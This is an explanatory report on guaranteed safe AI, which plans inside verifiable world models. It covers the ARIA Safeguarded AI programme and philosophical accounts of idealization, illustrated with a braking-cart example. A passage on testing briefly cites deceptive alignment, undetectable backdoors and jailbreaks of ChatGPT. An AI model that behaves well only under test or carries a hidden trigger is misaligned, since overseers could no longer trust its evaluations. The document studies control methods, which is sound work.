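# Deliberately idealized world models as a basis for verifiable safe planning

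## How planning inside a checkable model is meant to make AI safe

Guaranteed safe AI is a family of proposals for controlling artificial intelligence with mathematical proof. Before acting, the AI system works out a plan inside a world model, a mathematical description of how the world may change in response to the system's actions. A separate program then checks whether the plan is safe in that model, and the system carries out only plans that pass. The world model is always simpler than the world. It leaves most things out and includes assumptions that its builders know are false, such as a perfectly flat floor or a brake that always pulls equally hard. Philosophers of science call these deliberate falsehoods idealizations. Engineers have long faced the question of whether people can learn much about the real world from a proof about an idealized model, and the same question applies to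 the AI proposals.

### A cart and a wall

In a small example that has all the parts, a cart rolls towards a wall at 10 m/s, and its brakes slow it by 5 m/s every second (5 m/s²). The model describes the situation at any moment with two numbers, the distance x to the wall and the speed v, which together are the *state*. The cart's controller has two *actions*, coasting and braking. The world model is the rule that gives the next state from the current state and action. The distance shrinks at the rate v. The speed stays the same while the cart coasts and falls at 5 m/s² while it brakes, until the cart stops.

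The *safety specification* is a formal statement of which outcomes are acceptable, in the vocabulary of the world model. Here it can be as short as "x stays above zero". The *planner* searches for the actions that score best in the model. If the score rewards getting close to the wall quickly, a planner will coast for as long as it can. It might propose coasting until the wall is 12 m away and then braking, which is a plan for one run. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for each situation, such as "coast while the wall is more than 12 m away, otherwise brake".

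The *verifier* checks the plan against the specification. A braking cart travels v²/2a before it stops, where a is the deceleration. Here that distance is 100/10 = 10 m, so the cart stops 2 m short of the wall and the plan is safe. The verifier needs a *certificate*, which is evidence it can check, and here a line of algebra is enough. While the cart brakes, x − v²/10 stays constant because both terms fall at the rate v. It equals 12 − 10 = 2 when braking begins, and v²/10 is never negative, so x never drops below 2.

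Anyone can check that quantity without knowing how it was found. Much of the approach's appeal comes from this separation between finding a certificate and checking it. Finding one for a complicated system may take enormous ingenuity, but an AI that nobody trusts can do it, provided that the program that checks the result is small and sound.

### The three components and the three conditions

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) named and defined this family of approaches. Its seventeen authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. In their account, a guaranteed safe system comes with a quantitative safety guarantee that rests on a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. Definition 3.1 sets three conditions for such a system.

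1. The specification encodes society's criteria for acceptable risk, which people should ideally settle by collective deliberation.
2. The verifier provides a quantitative guarantee that the system satisfies the specification with respect to the world model. A proof qualifies, and so does a bound on a probability, or an assurance that an estimate converges on the right answer as computation grows.
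3. The world model covers all potential future effects of the system and its environment that matter to the specification. Where feasible, it errs on the cautious side and allows for more than can really happen.

The last of these is by far the hardest to meet. For the cart, it requires a model of everything that could make the cart hit the wall, such as a wet floor, a worn brake pad, or someone pushing from behind.

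An appendix to the paper gives the definition in symbols. A policy takes the history of observations and actions and returns a probability distribution over the next action. A world model is a function m: S × A → P(Δ(O × S)), which takes a state from S and an action from A and returns a set of probability distributions over the next observation and state. A single distribution would be enough for ordinary chance, such as a dice roll, but a set can also represent Knightian uncertainty, where nobody can justify one particular probability and a range is needed instead. The specification gives each pair of policy and world model a value between 0 and 1, the verifier computes or estimates that value, and the system qualifies if the result lies in a permissible range. The verifier works only with policies and models, and the real world does not appear in the formulas.

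Dalrymple and colleagues sort world models into six levels by how much safety each would give if people managed to build it. The cart examples in the table were added for this report to make the levels concrete.

| Level | World model | What it might be for the cart |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None. Assumptions about the world lie implicit in the training data and the implementation | A neural network that learned to brake from recordings |
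| 1 | A trained simulator that works as a black box | A network that predicts the next camera image |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of probabilistic causal models, which people test by checking whether it gives enough credence to models of their own | A learned system that has to rate the textbook braking formula as plausible |
| 3 | One or more probabilistic causal models, perhaps drafted by machine, that human experts audit in full | A readable model of brake wear and floor grip that engineers go through line by line |
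| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of physical law | A braking model with a proof that it rules out nothing that the physics of friction permits |
| 5 | None. The specification has to hold in every possible world | A proof that the control software never orders braking and accelerating at once, whatever goes on outside it |

Level 0 of the scale has no world model because nobody has written the assumptions down, and level 5 has none because it makes no assumptions. Few interesting specifications can reach level 5. For example, "the cart never hits the wall" can't reach it because there are possible worlds in which brakes do nothing.

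Engineers write world models by hand for aircraft controllers and self-driving cars, and Dalrymple and colleagues put this manual work at level 4 or 5. That seems generous, because a handwritten model does not usually come with a proof that it follows from physics. For systems as complex as an economy or an ecosystem, Dalrymple and colleagues expect that machines will have to do much of the modelling. A language model could write the world model as a probabilistic program, which would reach level 2, 3 or possibly 4 depending on how thoroughly people audit it. One system can also mix levels, with a strict model of its own sensors and a looser one of the people around it.

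The paper grades specifications and verifiers in the same way. Specifications range from level 0, where there is none, to level 7, which encodes everything humans might want in every context. "x stays above zero" is at level 3 because it is a handwritten rule for one limited property. Verifiers range from level 0 to level 10. Strong guarantees start at level 8, where a tester can calculate how much of the space of cases is untested. Level 9 requires a sound upper bound on the probability of failure.

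The authors' examples show how much the demands on a world model can vary. For translating programs from C into Rust, the world model consists of constraints on the program's inputs and a description of what an attacker can and cannot do. An AI that designs interventions to stabilise the climate needs a world model that covers the dynamics of the climate under each intervention.

### Why testing alone does not satisfy the authors

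AI developers mostly judge safety by testing. They run evaluations, which score a model's answers to a set of questions, and red-teaming, in which skilled people try to provoke bad behaviour. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that both methods find faults, but object that finding none doesn't show a system is safe. OpenAI's ChatGPT went through months of evaluation, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. A malicious developer could even use cryptography to plant a backdoor that is very hard to detect without knowing the trigger.

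Test results also carry over only to conditions like those of the test. The paper gives the example of an autonomous car that drives a million miles without the test driver intervening, and infers that its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. (This inference is somewhat hasty, because a car that fails once per million miles on average has a 37% chance of driving that far without a failure. Excluding such a rate with 95% confidence would take about three million failure-free miles.) The estimate would no longer hold if human drivers became more aggressive around autonomous cars once they were used to them. Over long periods, conditions are bound to change, and powerful AI would itself be one of the causes. Another concern is deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well only when it detects features unique to tests.

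Bridge building is the historical parallel offered for this approach. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s fell down within the decade. After civil engineers gained a deeper theoretical understanding, failures dropped below 0.4% per decade. Materials and inspection surely improved as well, so theory does not explain the whole decline. Still, bridge designers today calculate before building, and nobody would accept a handful of test crossings instead.

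Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, gives probably the clearest form of the argument. An evaluation samples answers to a finite list of questions and estimates how often they are unsafe. The goal is a statement about an infinite family I of starting conditions: for *every* condition C in I, the probability that the system goes on to do something unsafe is at most p. A proof can establish this, but sampling cannot without assumptions about how the untested conditions resemble the tested ones. Proofs are about mathematical objects, so a proof about what happens in an environment requires a mathematical model of that environment.

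Dalrymple and colleagues leave open the option of interpreting the AI system's own workings and proving things about those instead, but they suspect that this is often harder. A world may be easier to describe than a policy that succeeds in it. The rules of chess, for example, fit on a page, but nobody can explain how to play well in that space.

One objection is that the real world is too complicated for any model to be accurate enough. The authors give three answers. First, a world model can include a measure of its own uncertainty, and if people can bound the chance that it errs at each step, they can carry that bound through to the final guarantee. This is sound, but the difficulty then lies in finding the bound. Second, they argue that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity would show that accurate world models are possible. That may well be true,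 but it doesn't follow that people could read or audit those models, and the authors concede that a model of human behaviour may have to sacrifice either accuracy or intelligibility. Third, they argue that every strategy for safe AI depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes them explicit. This seems right, and it is very useful because explicit assumptions are easier to criticise, though making them explicit doesn't make them more likely to be true.

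### The form of the guarantee

Every guarantee of this kind is conditional. If the world behaves as the model describes, the plan meets the specification. This can be written as an argument with two premises and a conclusion, where M is the model.

1. In every course of events that M allows, the plan meets the specification.
2. What happens in the real world is, in every respect that matters to the specification, a course of events that M allows.
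3. Therefore the plan meets the specification in the real world.

The verifier establishes line 1, possibly beyond reasonable doubt, but provides no support for line 2. If the floor is wet and the cart slows at only 4 m/s², it needs 12.5 m to stop, and with 12 m available it hits the wall at 2 m/s. The algebra is correct, but the proof assumed stronger braking than the cart has on a wet floor.

A guarantee stated as a probability still applies only within the model. If a chance of harm below one in 10,000 is calculated within the model, anyone estimating the chance in the real world has to add the chance that the model is wrong.

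No real brake delivers exactly 5 m/s² every time, so line 2 is strictly false for the cart, as the model's builders knew when they wrote it. The plan may still be safe, because if the real brakes always do better than 5 m/s², the cart stops earlier. An idealized model can therefore support a true conclusion even though it is false, but only if a weaker premise replaces line 2, here that the brakes are at least as strong as in the model. Somebody has to find that weaker premise in each case and give reasons for believing it.

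### Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK government research funder, has put £59 million into a programme that aims to build this architecture. David "davidad" Dalrymple, first author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, became the programme's first director, and ARIA published the founding thesis in February 2024.

That thesis centred on a "gatekeeper". In the workflow Dalrymple described, AI models of roughly human ability would help experts write a mathematical model of one application, such as a power grid, and a safety specification. People would review every change, as programmers review each other's code, because trust in everything else would depend on these documents. A second group of AI systems, possibly far more able than humans, would search for proofs. Meanwhile, a training loop would turn a powerful general model into a controller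 for which such proofs were feasible. Finally, a formally verified proof checker would accept or reject the proof certificate, and only an accepted controller would go into service. Dalrymple's sample specification required a chance below one in 10,000 that the controller would harm someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing.

The plan was to show all this in at least one narrow domain where full use might be worth billions of pounds. Candidates included electricity balancing, supply chains, clinical trials and mobile networks. Dalrymple wanted domains whose science is settled and whose behaviour is not too sensitive to starting conditions, so that the difficulty would come from "a lot of moving parts". The programme would therefore begin where line 2 of the argument is easiest to defend. Dalrymple also hoped that the major players would choose to use advanced AI only under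 such guarantees. In Dalrymple's simplified game-theoretic model, this could be in all their interests if the approach could end the acute danger from AI within 15 years and, along the way, yield more than 5% of the economic value of unrestricted AI.

Work on applications began on a small scale. In April 2025 the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reported that nine teams across the UK were developing methods for quantitative safety guarantees. ARIA had also set aside £18 million for a single organisation to do the machine-learning work, but in November 2025 it stopped the selection shortly before applications closed. In an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that commercial models had improved faster than expected and that many of the abilities the money was meant to create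 would soon arrive without it. Dalrymple had also thought it more likely than not that no applicant would win, and now considered the toolkit of modelling languages and proof checkers a better investment. As a first demonstration, Dalrymple favoured a formally verified firewall for connections over the open internet, on which power grids and air traffic control have come to depend.

ARIA later also dropped the planned second round of funding for physical applications. Its programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, says this was because events had refuted the hypothesis that the riskiest AI might not become openly available. Dalrymple moved to an advisory role, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, took over as director.

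In the second thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann moves the £18 million to tooling and makes cybersecurity the first application. Physical systems such as energy, transport and medical devices are to follow as the tools mature. Ammann also judges that a timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, and aims instead to make society more resilient. The programme is due to end in late 2027, which leaves little time for work on physical systems.

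Cybersecurity suits the method because its threats can be more fully described. ARIA's call for proposals of 20 May, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), argues that attacks made purely by sending data to a machine have a bounded surface, which people can in principle describe completely. Nobody could describe a hospital or a motorway in the same way. The call still warns that a proof may not be enough, because the specification may be incomplete, the description of the attacker may omit real routes of attack, and assumptions about the underlying machinery may fail in use. The projects therefore run in eight-week cycles: a team spends six weeks building and verifying a component, an independent team spends one week trying to break it, and the last week is for review and setting a new target. The first projects were due to start in September 2026, and ARIA has since announced eight, with £22 million in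 funding.

The work so far is mostly theory and groundwork. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* project list of June 2026 names 22 theory teams, which are to jointly produce one dissertation-length definition of languages for world models, specifications and certificates. By September, ARIA's *Funded projects* marked at least seven of these projects as closed. On the applied side, a team led by the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people working in pharmaceutical supply chains and built a library of mathematical models of the processes involved. According to ARIA, the team is now working with industrial partners to build and test AI tools. ARIA does not report any physical system that runs under a gatekeeper.

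Dalrymple's bet that the ability to find proofs would arrive without public money looks good at the end of 2026, at least for software. In *AlphaProof Code*, a Google project, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write about 6.5 million lines of machine-checked proof about the code behind the messaging service Signal. All of these proofs depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description that are assumed to be correct.

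## What philosophers mean by idealization

The proofs about Signal's code depend on a processor description that everyone hopes is correct, whereas the proof about the cart depends on a braking figure known to be inexact. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1980s about when people may rely on such statements. They rarely had safety in mind, but most of their proposals yield a test for a safety model.

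### False statements and omissions

The philosopher Martin Jones (2005) distinguished idealization, in which a model misrepresents a feature of the world, from abstraction, in which it omits the feature without misrepresenting it. Many philosophers now make this distinction, as Knuuttila and Morgan (2019) report in *Deidealization*. On this view, an abstraction gives a true but partial picture.

Leaving the cart's colour out of the model is an omission, while describing the brakes as perfectly even is a falsehood. Wind is harder to classify. The model leaves it out too, but under the model's rule the speed falls by 5 m/s each second while the cart brakes, whatever else is going on. If a tailwind can change that figure, the rule is false. When a rule gives exactly one next state, leaving out something that matters amounts to stating that it has no effect. Similarly, Mehmet Elgin and Elliott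 Sober (2002) say that an idealized causal model describes some of the causes correctly but rests on the false assumption that others are absent.

A model can omit wind without implying that there is none if it allows for a range, for example a fall of between 4 and 6 m/s each second. This is a practical reason to include sets of probability distributions in a world model, as Dalrymple and colleagues' definition does. Jones's distinction therefore leads to a test of whether the builders allowed for the effects of everything they left out.

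Jones does not require that anyone intended the falsehood. Intention matters for safety, because a builder who knows that a statement is false can look for the damage it might do. An unnoticed falsehood is just an error. This distinction is less clear in machine-learned models. Sullivan's *Do ML models represent their targets?* lists falsehoods that can enter a model at every stage from design to use. The simplest neural network design treats all inputs as causally independent, even when the network predicts disease from inputs that influence one another. A trained network may also rely on convenient proxies instead of causes. If an AI system drafts a world model, human auditors have to find such falsehoods before they can decide which ones to keep.

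### Falsehoods that science later removes

Ernan McMullin (1985) called deliberately simplifying a problem to make it solvable "Galilean idealization". Galileo did this when he ignored friction and air resistance in studying motion. McMullin defended the practice on the grounds that scientists can later add the complications back. For example, a physicist can correct a pendulum model that ignores air resistance by adding a term to the force. If corrections made for good physical reasons bring the predictions closer to the measurements, the simple model probably captured something real.

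Luo and Chua (2026), in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, discuss McMullin's example of the hydrogen atom. In 1913 Niels Bohr treated the nucleus as immovable and ignored relativity, although the electron moves fast enough in low orbits for relativity to matter. Arnold Sommerfeld added relativity a few years later. His model predicted the fine structure of hydrogen's spectrum (small splittings in its lines) and matched Bohr's results when the electron is slow. Bohr's main results had therefore not depended on the false assumption about relativity.

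John Earman, a philosopher of physics, turned this into the principle that an effect is not genuine if it disappears without the idealizations. The same applies to safety results. The proof that the cart stops before the wall still holds if the braking deceleration drops from 5 to 4.5 m/s², because the cart then needs 11.1 m to stop and has 12 m. The proof fails below about 4.2 m/s².

McMullin's corrections came as physics advanced, but a safety guarantee has to hold when someone relies on it, so a promise to correct the model later is not enough. The philosopher Robert Batterman also finds it paradoxical to justify a falsehood by its future removal. For safety, Lawrence Sklar's distinction between controllable and uncontrollable idealizations, which Knuuttila and Morgan discuss, is more useful. An idealization is controllable if we can work out from theory how, and by how much, results about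 the model will differ from the real system. Ignoring brake wear is controllable if engineers know that the pads lose at most a tenth of their force between services. Nobody has a comparable theory of how pedestrians will react to a new kind of vehicle.

In *Three Kinds of Idealization*, Weisberg (2007) added two kinds to McMullin's. In *minimalist* idealization, scientists include only the core causes of a phenomenon in a model and don't plan to restore the rest, because more detail would not improve the explanation. In *multiple-models* idealization, they use several models that contradict one another, because no single model serves every purpose. Weather forecasters, for example, run several models with different simplifications.

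Minimalist models are poorly suited to guarantees because they include only core causes. A minimalist model of how the cart stops would include its brakes but leave out a wet floor. Using several models is more promising, because a verifier can check the same plan in each. The biologist Richard Levins argued in 1966 that if models with different simplifications lead to the same result, the result probably does not depend on any one simplification. This works only if the models do not share the false assumption that matters. If five braking models all assume a dry floor, a plan can pass the check in all five and still be unsafe on a wet floor.

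### Harmless distortions and rare accidents

Michael Strevens (2008) argued that falsehoods in a good explanation are harmless because they distort only what makes no difference to the thing explained. Under Boyle's law, halving the volume of a gas at constant temperature doubles its pressure. Textbooks derive the law by assuming that gas molecules never collide, although in a real gas they collide constantly. For Strevens, this false assumption conveys the truth that collisions make no difference to the law. Elgin and Sober give a similar but quantitative test, in which an idealization is harmless if correcting it would not change the predicted value of the effect much.

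Whether an assumption passes Elgin and Sober's test then depends on which effect people choose. Suppose that the floor is wet on one run in 10,000, and that the cart needs 10 m to stop on a dry floor and 12.5 m on a wet one. The model assumes that the floor is always dry. Correcting this raises the average stopping distance by a quarter of a millimetre, from 10 m to 10.00025 m, so the assumption is harmless by their test if the effect is the average stopping distance. But if only 12 m is available, the cart hits the wall on every wet run, and the correction also raises the chance of hitting the wall from zero to one in 10,000.

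This is a general problem with rare accidents. Their causes are usually absent, so they barely affect averages, and anyone who identifies the important factors by studying normal operation will tend to discard them. Angela Potochnik's criterion for causal explanations is better suited to safety when applied to the accident itself. It requires an explanation to include every cause that significantly influences the probability of the event, and the wet floor would certainly be one of them.

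Even so, such a criterion is harder to apply before an accident than after one. An investigator can trace the causes of a single crash backwards, but a verifier has to exclude every kind of crash, including those that have never happened. A worn brake pad makes a difference to some crashes and a push from behind to others, so the model has to include both.

### When a limit misleads

Another kind of false assumption is that something very large is infinite, or that something very small is zero. In *Approximation and Idealization*, Norton (2012) shows that taking such limits can go wrong in ways that are easy to miss. Norton defines an *approximation* as an inexact description of the real system, and an *idealization* as another system, real or imaginary, some of whose properties inexactly describe the real one.

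A stone that falls from rest through thin air has speed (g/k)(1 − e^(−kt)) after time t, where g is the acceleration due to gravity and k is a small friction coefficient. During the early part of the fall, this is almost exactly gt. Saying that the stone's speed is about gt is an approximation, whereas introducing an imaginary stone that falls through a vacuum at a speed of exactly gt is an idealization in Norton's sense. The imaginary stone does no harm here. Whether a substitute works also depends on which property people care about. A clay brick can stand in for a wooden block if the question is how it stacks, but not how it floats.

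Moving from an approximation to an imaginary system can fail when infinity is involved. Norton compares the ratio of surface area to volume in three shapes that grow without end.

| Growing shape | Value that its ratio approaches | Infinite shape that it seems to approach | Ratio of the infinite shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| A capsule, which is a cylinder of radius 1 with round caps, made ever longer | 2 | Infinite cylinder | 2 |
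| A sphere, made ever larger | 0 | None | None |
| An ellipsoid of radius 1, made ever longer | 3π/4, about 2.36 | Infinite cylinder | 2 |

The idealization works for the capsule because an infinite cylinder has the ratio that very long capsules approach. An infinite sphere, however, does not exist, because all its points would have to lie infinitely far from the centre, and no point in space does.

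The infinite cylinder gives the wrong ratio of surface area to volume for a very long ellipsoid. If a is the distance from the ellipsoid's centre to its tip, its volume is 4πa/3 and its surface area approaches π²a as it grows, so the ratio approaches 3π/4. Around its middle, the ellipsoid looks more and more like a cylinder of radius 1. But halfway to the tip its radius is always √(1 − 1/4), about 0.87, so stretching the ellipsoid never removes its taper. The infinite cylinder has no taper, and its ratio of 2 is about 15% too low.

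Norton's main examples come from physics. A finite chain of masses joined by springs conserves energy, but an infinite chain can start to move without a cause. When finite and infinite systems conflict, Norton gives priority to the finite ones and says physicists should restrict the infinite model until it matches them.

Control engineers often use a limit of this kind when they assume that a controller reacts instantly. Suppose the specification allows the cart to touch the wall but not run into it, and the policy is to brake exactly 10 m away. In a model where the controller checks the distance continuously, the cart stops just as it touches the wall, so the verifier accepts the policy. A real controller might check 100 times a second. The cart travels 10 cm between checks, so it may brake 10 cm too late and hit the wall at up to 1 m/s. Faster checking brings this maximum impact speed closer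 to zero, but a collision remains possible at every real checking rate. The limit therefore approximates the impact speed well but gives the wrong answer about whether the policy meets the specification. Braking from 12 m would leave plenty of room, but someone has to notice that the margin is needed.

### Whether a model's parts can be judged separately

So far, the tests have assumed that people can examine a model's falsehoods one at a time. Rice (2019), in *Models Don’t Decompose That Way*, denies this for many of the best scientific models. The usual defence of idealization, Rice argues, needs three assumptions:

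1. The features of the real system that matter can be separated from those that don't.
2. The contributions of the model's accurate parts can be separated from those of its inaccurate parts.
3. The accurate parts match the features that matter, and the inaccurate parts distort only the others.

Rice leaves the first assumption aside and argues against the other two. His counterexample to the second is the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, which relates the pressure P, volume V and temperature T of an amount n of gas through a constant R. The theory behind the law assumes that molecules take up no space, exert no forces on one another and have statistically independent velocities. Physicists need the independence to apply the central limit theorem, by which the sum of many independent random quantities roughly follows a bell curve. This mathematics no longer applies without the false assumptions, so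 Rice sees no accurate core to isolate.

The example against the third assumption is the Hardy–Weinberg model from genetics. If two variants of a gene occur in the proportions p and q, the model predicts that the three possible combinations will occur in the proportions p², 2pq and q² in all later generations. It assumes an infinitely large population that mates at random, without selection, mutation or migration. Real populations are finite, so chance alone shifts the proportions of their gene variants over time. The model therefore distorts something that does make a difference, yet biologists still learn from it.

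Rice concludes that such models are distorted as a whole, and that scientists may use them because the mathematics shows how one quantity depends on another. That may be enough for understanding, but if Rice's conclusion holds for a safety model, engineers cannot approve it by checking its assumptions one by one. They would then have to test the whole model against the outcome the specification forbids.

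Rice's objection seems weaker against proofs than against explanations, because people can inspect what a proof needs from its premises. In the cart example, the false figure of 5 m/s² is built into the certificate, which requires x − v²/10 to stay constant, so in that sense the falsehood runs through the whole calculation, as Rice says. But if the real brakes deliver a different deceleration d, the quantity changes at the rate v(d/5 − 1). This rate is zero or positive whenever d is at least 5, so the proof needs only the weaker premise that the brakes are at least as strong as in the model. A model built on that premise is the simplest case of a sound over-approximation, a model that allows for everything the real system can do and usually more. Nobody knows a comparable premise for traffic or financial markets, so Rice's objection still applies there.

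Knuuttila and Morgan raise a different difficulty. Most of their examples come from economics, where researchers usually start with simple models. They rarely start from the full truth and simplify it, as philosophers often assume scientists do, so they have no steps to retrace. The mathematics also depends on the models' false assumptions. A standard model of saving, for example, has only two generations, workers and retired people, and adding children makes it more realistic but harder to work with. A correction may also work in one place and fail in another. Researchers testing ways to relieve poverty often adapt a model of behaviour successfully to one site and then find that it does not work elsewhere.

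They also warn that factors too small to matter individually may matter together. The cart, for example, has 12 m in which to stop and needs 10. Suppose the brakes respond a tenth of a second late, worn pads deliver 4.7 m/s² instead of 5, and the cart is moving at 10.3 m/s when its sensor reads 10. Any one of these alone brings the stopping distance to 11 m at most. Together they bring it to 12.3 m, so the cart hits the wall even though an engineer who tested each error separately would have passed all three.

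Luo and Chua accept that nobody can return to a complete description of the world, but argue that de-idealization doesn't require one. To de-idealize a model is to replace its falsehoods with truer statements, and this only has to show that the model is close enough to a more realistic one for the purpose at hand. The more realistic model may contain falsehoods of its own. Luo and Chua find several ways physicists de-idealize their models.

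One way is to embed the model in a larger family. The van der Waals equation, (P + an²/V²)(V − nb) = nRT, adds a number a for the attraction between molecules and a number b for the space they take up. As a and b go to zero, the equation becomes the ideal gas law. By comparing the two, physicists can see that the simple law is reliable at low pressure and high temperature. The comparison also weakens Rice's example, since physicists can adjust at least these two false assumptions separately, though van der Waals gases are still far from real ones.

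Another way is to reach the same result by different mathematics. Early models of black holes assumed perfect symmetry, and many physicists suspected that the singularities inside them, where the theory breaks down, came only from this assumption. Roger Penrose and Stephen Hawking later proved that singularities occur under much more general conditions, without assuming symmetry.

Luo and Chua also count measurement as a form of de-idealization. If refining a model brings its predictions closer to many different measurements, scientists can use the remaining gap to judge how far to trust the model.

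These methods differ greatly in how well they support guarantees. A larger family of models can supply a number that a verifier can use, such as the greatest error within a given range of pressures. The agreement about singularities shows that a feature is probably real, but gives no margin of safety. Measurement gives a margin only for conditions like those measured, which seldom include rare accidents. Two similar models can also make very different predictions, because in a chaotic system a tiny error in the equations can quickly grow into a large error in the predictions.

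### Good enough for a purpose

The philosopher Wendy Parker (2020) holds that people should judge a model by whether it is adequate for a particular purpose. Adequacy depends not only on how well the model matches its target, but also on who uses it, by what method and in what circumstances. A braking model may be adequate for a driver who keeps a generous distance but inadequate for a planner that searches for the last possible moment to brake.

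Parker's view also explains why a poor predictor can be a good basis for a guarantee. A model in which the cart always needs 15 m to stop is wrong on nearly every run, but no dangerous plan will pass a check against it as long as the true distance never exceeds 15 m. The same model is useless for parking the cart close to the wall. People therefore need to state a model's purpose before they can judge whether an error matters. For a safety guarantee, errors in one direction usually matter far more than errors in the other.

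Ronald Laymon (1989) wrote about idealization in engineering. A scientist whose idealized theory fails to fit an experiment has to find out whether the theory, the idealizations or the experiment is at fault. An engineer can often leave that question open and use a calculation in any case where a test shows that it comes close enough. To use it in a new case, the engineer needs a reason to expect the fit to be just as close there.

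A model can fit the data because its errors cancel. Suppose the cart's brakes deliver only 4.5 m/s², but the test track slopes gently uphill, which adds 0.5 m/s². The cart slows at 5 m/s², and the model appears correct. On the way back, the slope works against the brakes, so the cart slows at only 4 m/s² and needs 12.5 m to stop. More runs in the first direction would only have made the engineers more confident. Measuring the brakes and the slope separately would have revealed the fault, which is a good reason to examine a model's parts wherever possible.

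### Questions for a model that carries a guarantee

Apart from Laymon's, these accounts deal mainly with how models help people explain and predict, so they are of limited use in settling questions of safety. An explanation may need to cover only the typical case, but a guarantee has to cover every case within the model's operating envelope, the conditions under which its assumptions are meant to hold.

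The difference is clearest for very simple models. Sullivan discusses Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregation, in which people on a checkerboard move when too few of their neighbours resemble them, and the board ends up segregated. No real city works like this, and on one reading the model supports only the weaker claim that cities whose residents have such preferences are susceptible to segregation. Scientists make up for the falsehoods in the model by weakening the conclusion. This does not work for a safety proof, because "the cart tends not to hit the wall" is not a guarantee. Heavily idealized models may therefore be more useful for finding possible accidents than for ruling accidents out.

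With that limit in mind, the philosophers' tests give a verifier's users six questions to ask about a world model:

1. Which of its statements do the builders know to be false, and what have they left out without allowing for its effects?
2. In which direction, and by how much, can the falsehoods shift the outcome when they all act at once?
3. If the builders call a factor negligible, have they checked its effect on the chance of the forbidden accident, or only on the average run?
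4. Where the model treats something as infinite, instantaneous or exact, does the safety property also hold for the real, finite version?
5. Can the proof do without each false premise by using a weaker one that is true, and if not, what tests of the whole model take its place?
6. Under which conditions did anyone measure how well the model fits, and why should the fit be as good under the conditions that a new plan will create?

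## Models that allow for more than can happen

The proof about the cart held despite a false braking figure because it assumed only that the real brakes are at least as strong as those in the model. Engineers can write weaker premises like this into a world model from the start. The model then gives a range of decelerations instead of a single figure, and the verifier checks the plan against the whole range. Such a model is a sound over-approximation, which may be vague as long as it includes everything that can happen in the world. Sound over-approximations are the main technical answer to the worry that safety proofs rest on false models.

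### The condition for soundness

Dalrymple and colleagues define soundness by comparing two routes from a real situation to a simplified description of what happens next. Let X be the set of detailed states of the real system and A the set of simplified states. The real dynamics f lead from one detailed state to the next, and the model's dynamics g do the same for simplified states. A relation a links each detailed state to the simplified states that describe it. The condition is

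f∘a ⪯ a∘g,

where the steps run from left to right. On the left, the world takes a step and someone then simplifies the result. On the right, someone simplifies the starting state and the model then takes a step. The symbol ⪯ means that the right-hand side allows for everything on the left, and possibly for more.

In the paper, f and g return probability distributions, which this example omits for simplicity. Suppose the cart is moving at 10 m/s and its brakes slow it by 3.7 m/s² over the next tenth of a second. Its speed falls to 9.63 m/s. A model that allows for any deceleration between 2.5 and 5 m/s² gives a range of 9.5 to 9.75 m/s, which includes the true speed. The original model gives exactly 9.5 m/s, so it is not sound.

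A safety proof about the model carries over to the real cart because soundness applies at every step. The cart's real starting state fits one of the model's starting states. If the real state fits a state the model allows at one step, soundness ensures that the next real state does too, and so on to the end of the run. The model therefore allows everything the real cart does, which every guarantee requires. If the verifier has shown that the model never allows an unsafe state, the real cart never enters one.

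Any violation in reality must also count as a violation in the model. If the cart has to keep half a metre from the wall and the model rounds distances up to whole metres, a cart 30 cm from the wall counts as a metre away and passes the check. Only claims about every possible course of events carry over from the model to reality. In the model with a range, the cart *can* stop within 10 m because the range includes strong brakes, but the real brakes may be weaker. A failed check is also inconclusive, because the crash that the verifier found may be one of the extra possibilities that never occur in reality.

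### The price of caution

If engineers know only that the brakes slow the cart at between 2.5 and 5 m/s², the certified stopping distance from 10 m/s is 100/(2 × 2.5) = 20 m. The earlier certificate still works if x − v²/5 replaces x − v²/10 as the quantity that never falls during braking. A cart that starts braking 22 m from the wall therefore stops at least 2 m short of it, even if the deceleration varies within that range.

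The table shows how quickly the cost rises as the lower limit falls. The speeds are rounded down.

| Weakest braking the model allows | Certified stopping distance from 10 m/s | Highest certified speed with 12 m to stop |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s² | 10 m | 10.9 m/s |
| 4 m/s² | 12.5 m | 9.7 m/s |
| 2.5 m/s² | 20 m | 7.7 m/s |
| 1 m/s² | 50 m | 4.8 m/s |
| 0.5 m/s² | 100 m | 3.4 m/s |
| 0 | None | 0 |

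If the lower limit on braking is zero, the brakes may do nothing, and no distance is long enough to guarantee a stop. The verifier then rejects every plan in which the cart moves towards the wall, unless the guarantee covers only a short time. A cart at 10 m/s cannot reach a wall 31 m away within three seconds, whatever its brakes do. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest limiting guarantees in this way, so that an AI system has to pass a new check at the end of each period or switch to a safe mode. This helps only if the system has a safe mode, which a cart without dependable brakes lacks.

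As a precaution, the cart reserves 20 m for stopping on every run, including the many on which nothing is wrong. If its brakes usually deliver 4.9 m/s², it usually stops after 10.2 m and leaves nearly half of that distance unused.

Caution is also wasteful when a model treats connected uncertainties as separate. Suppose that a second cart follows the first, both at 10 m/s, and that they brake at the same moment. If the braking of each can vary separately between 2.5 and 5 m/s², the front cart may stop in 10 m while the rear one needs 20 m, so they need a gap of 10 m. But if the whole range comes from the condition of a floor that they share, both slow down equally and need almost no gap. The model with separate ranges is sound, but it allows for a floor that is dry under one cart and wet under the other at every moment. (The example also shows that the cautious assumption depends on the specification: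 strong brakes are the danger in the front cart and weak ones in the rear cart.)

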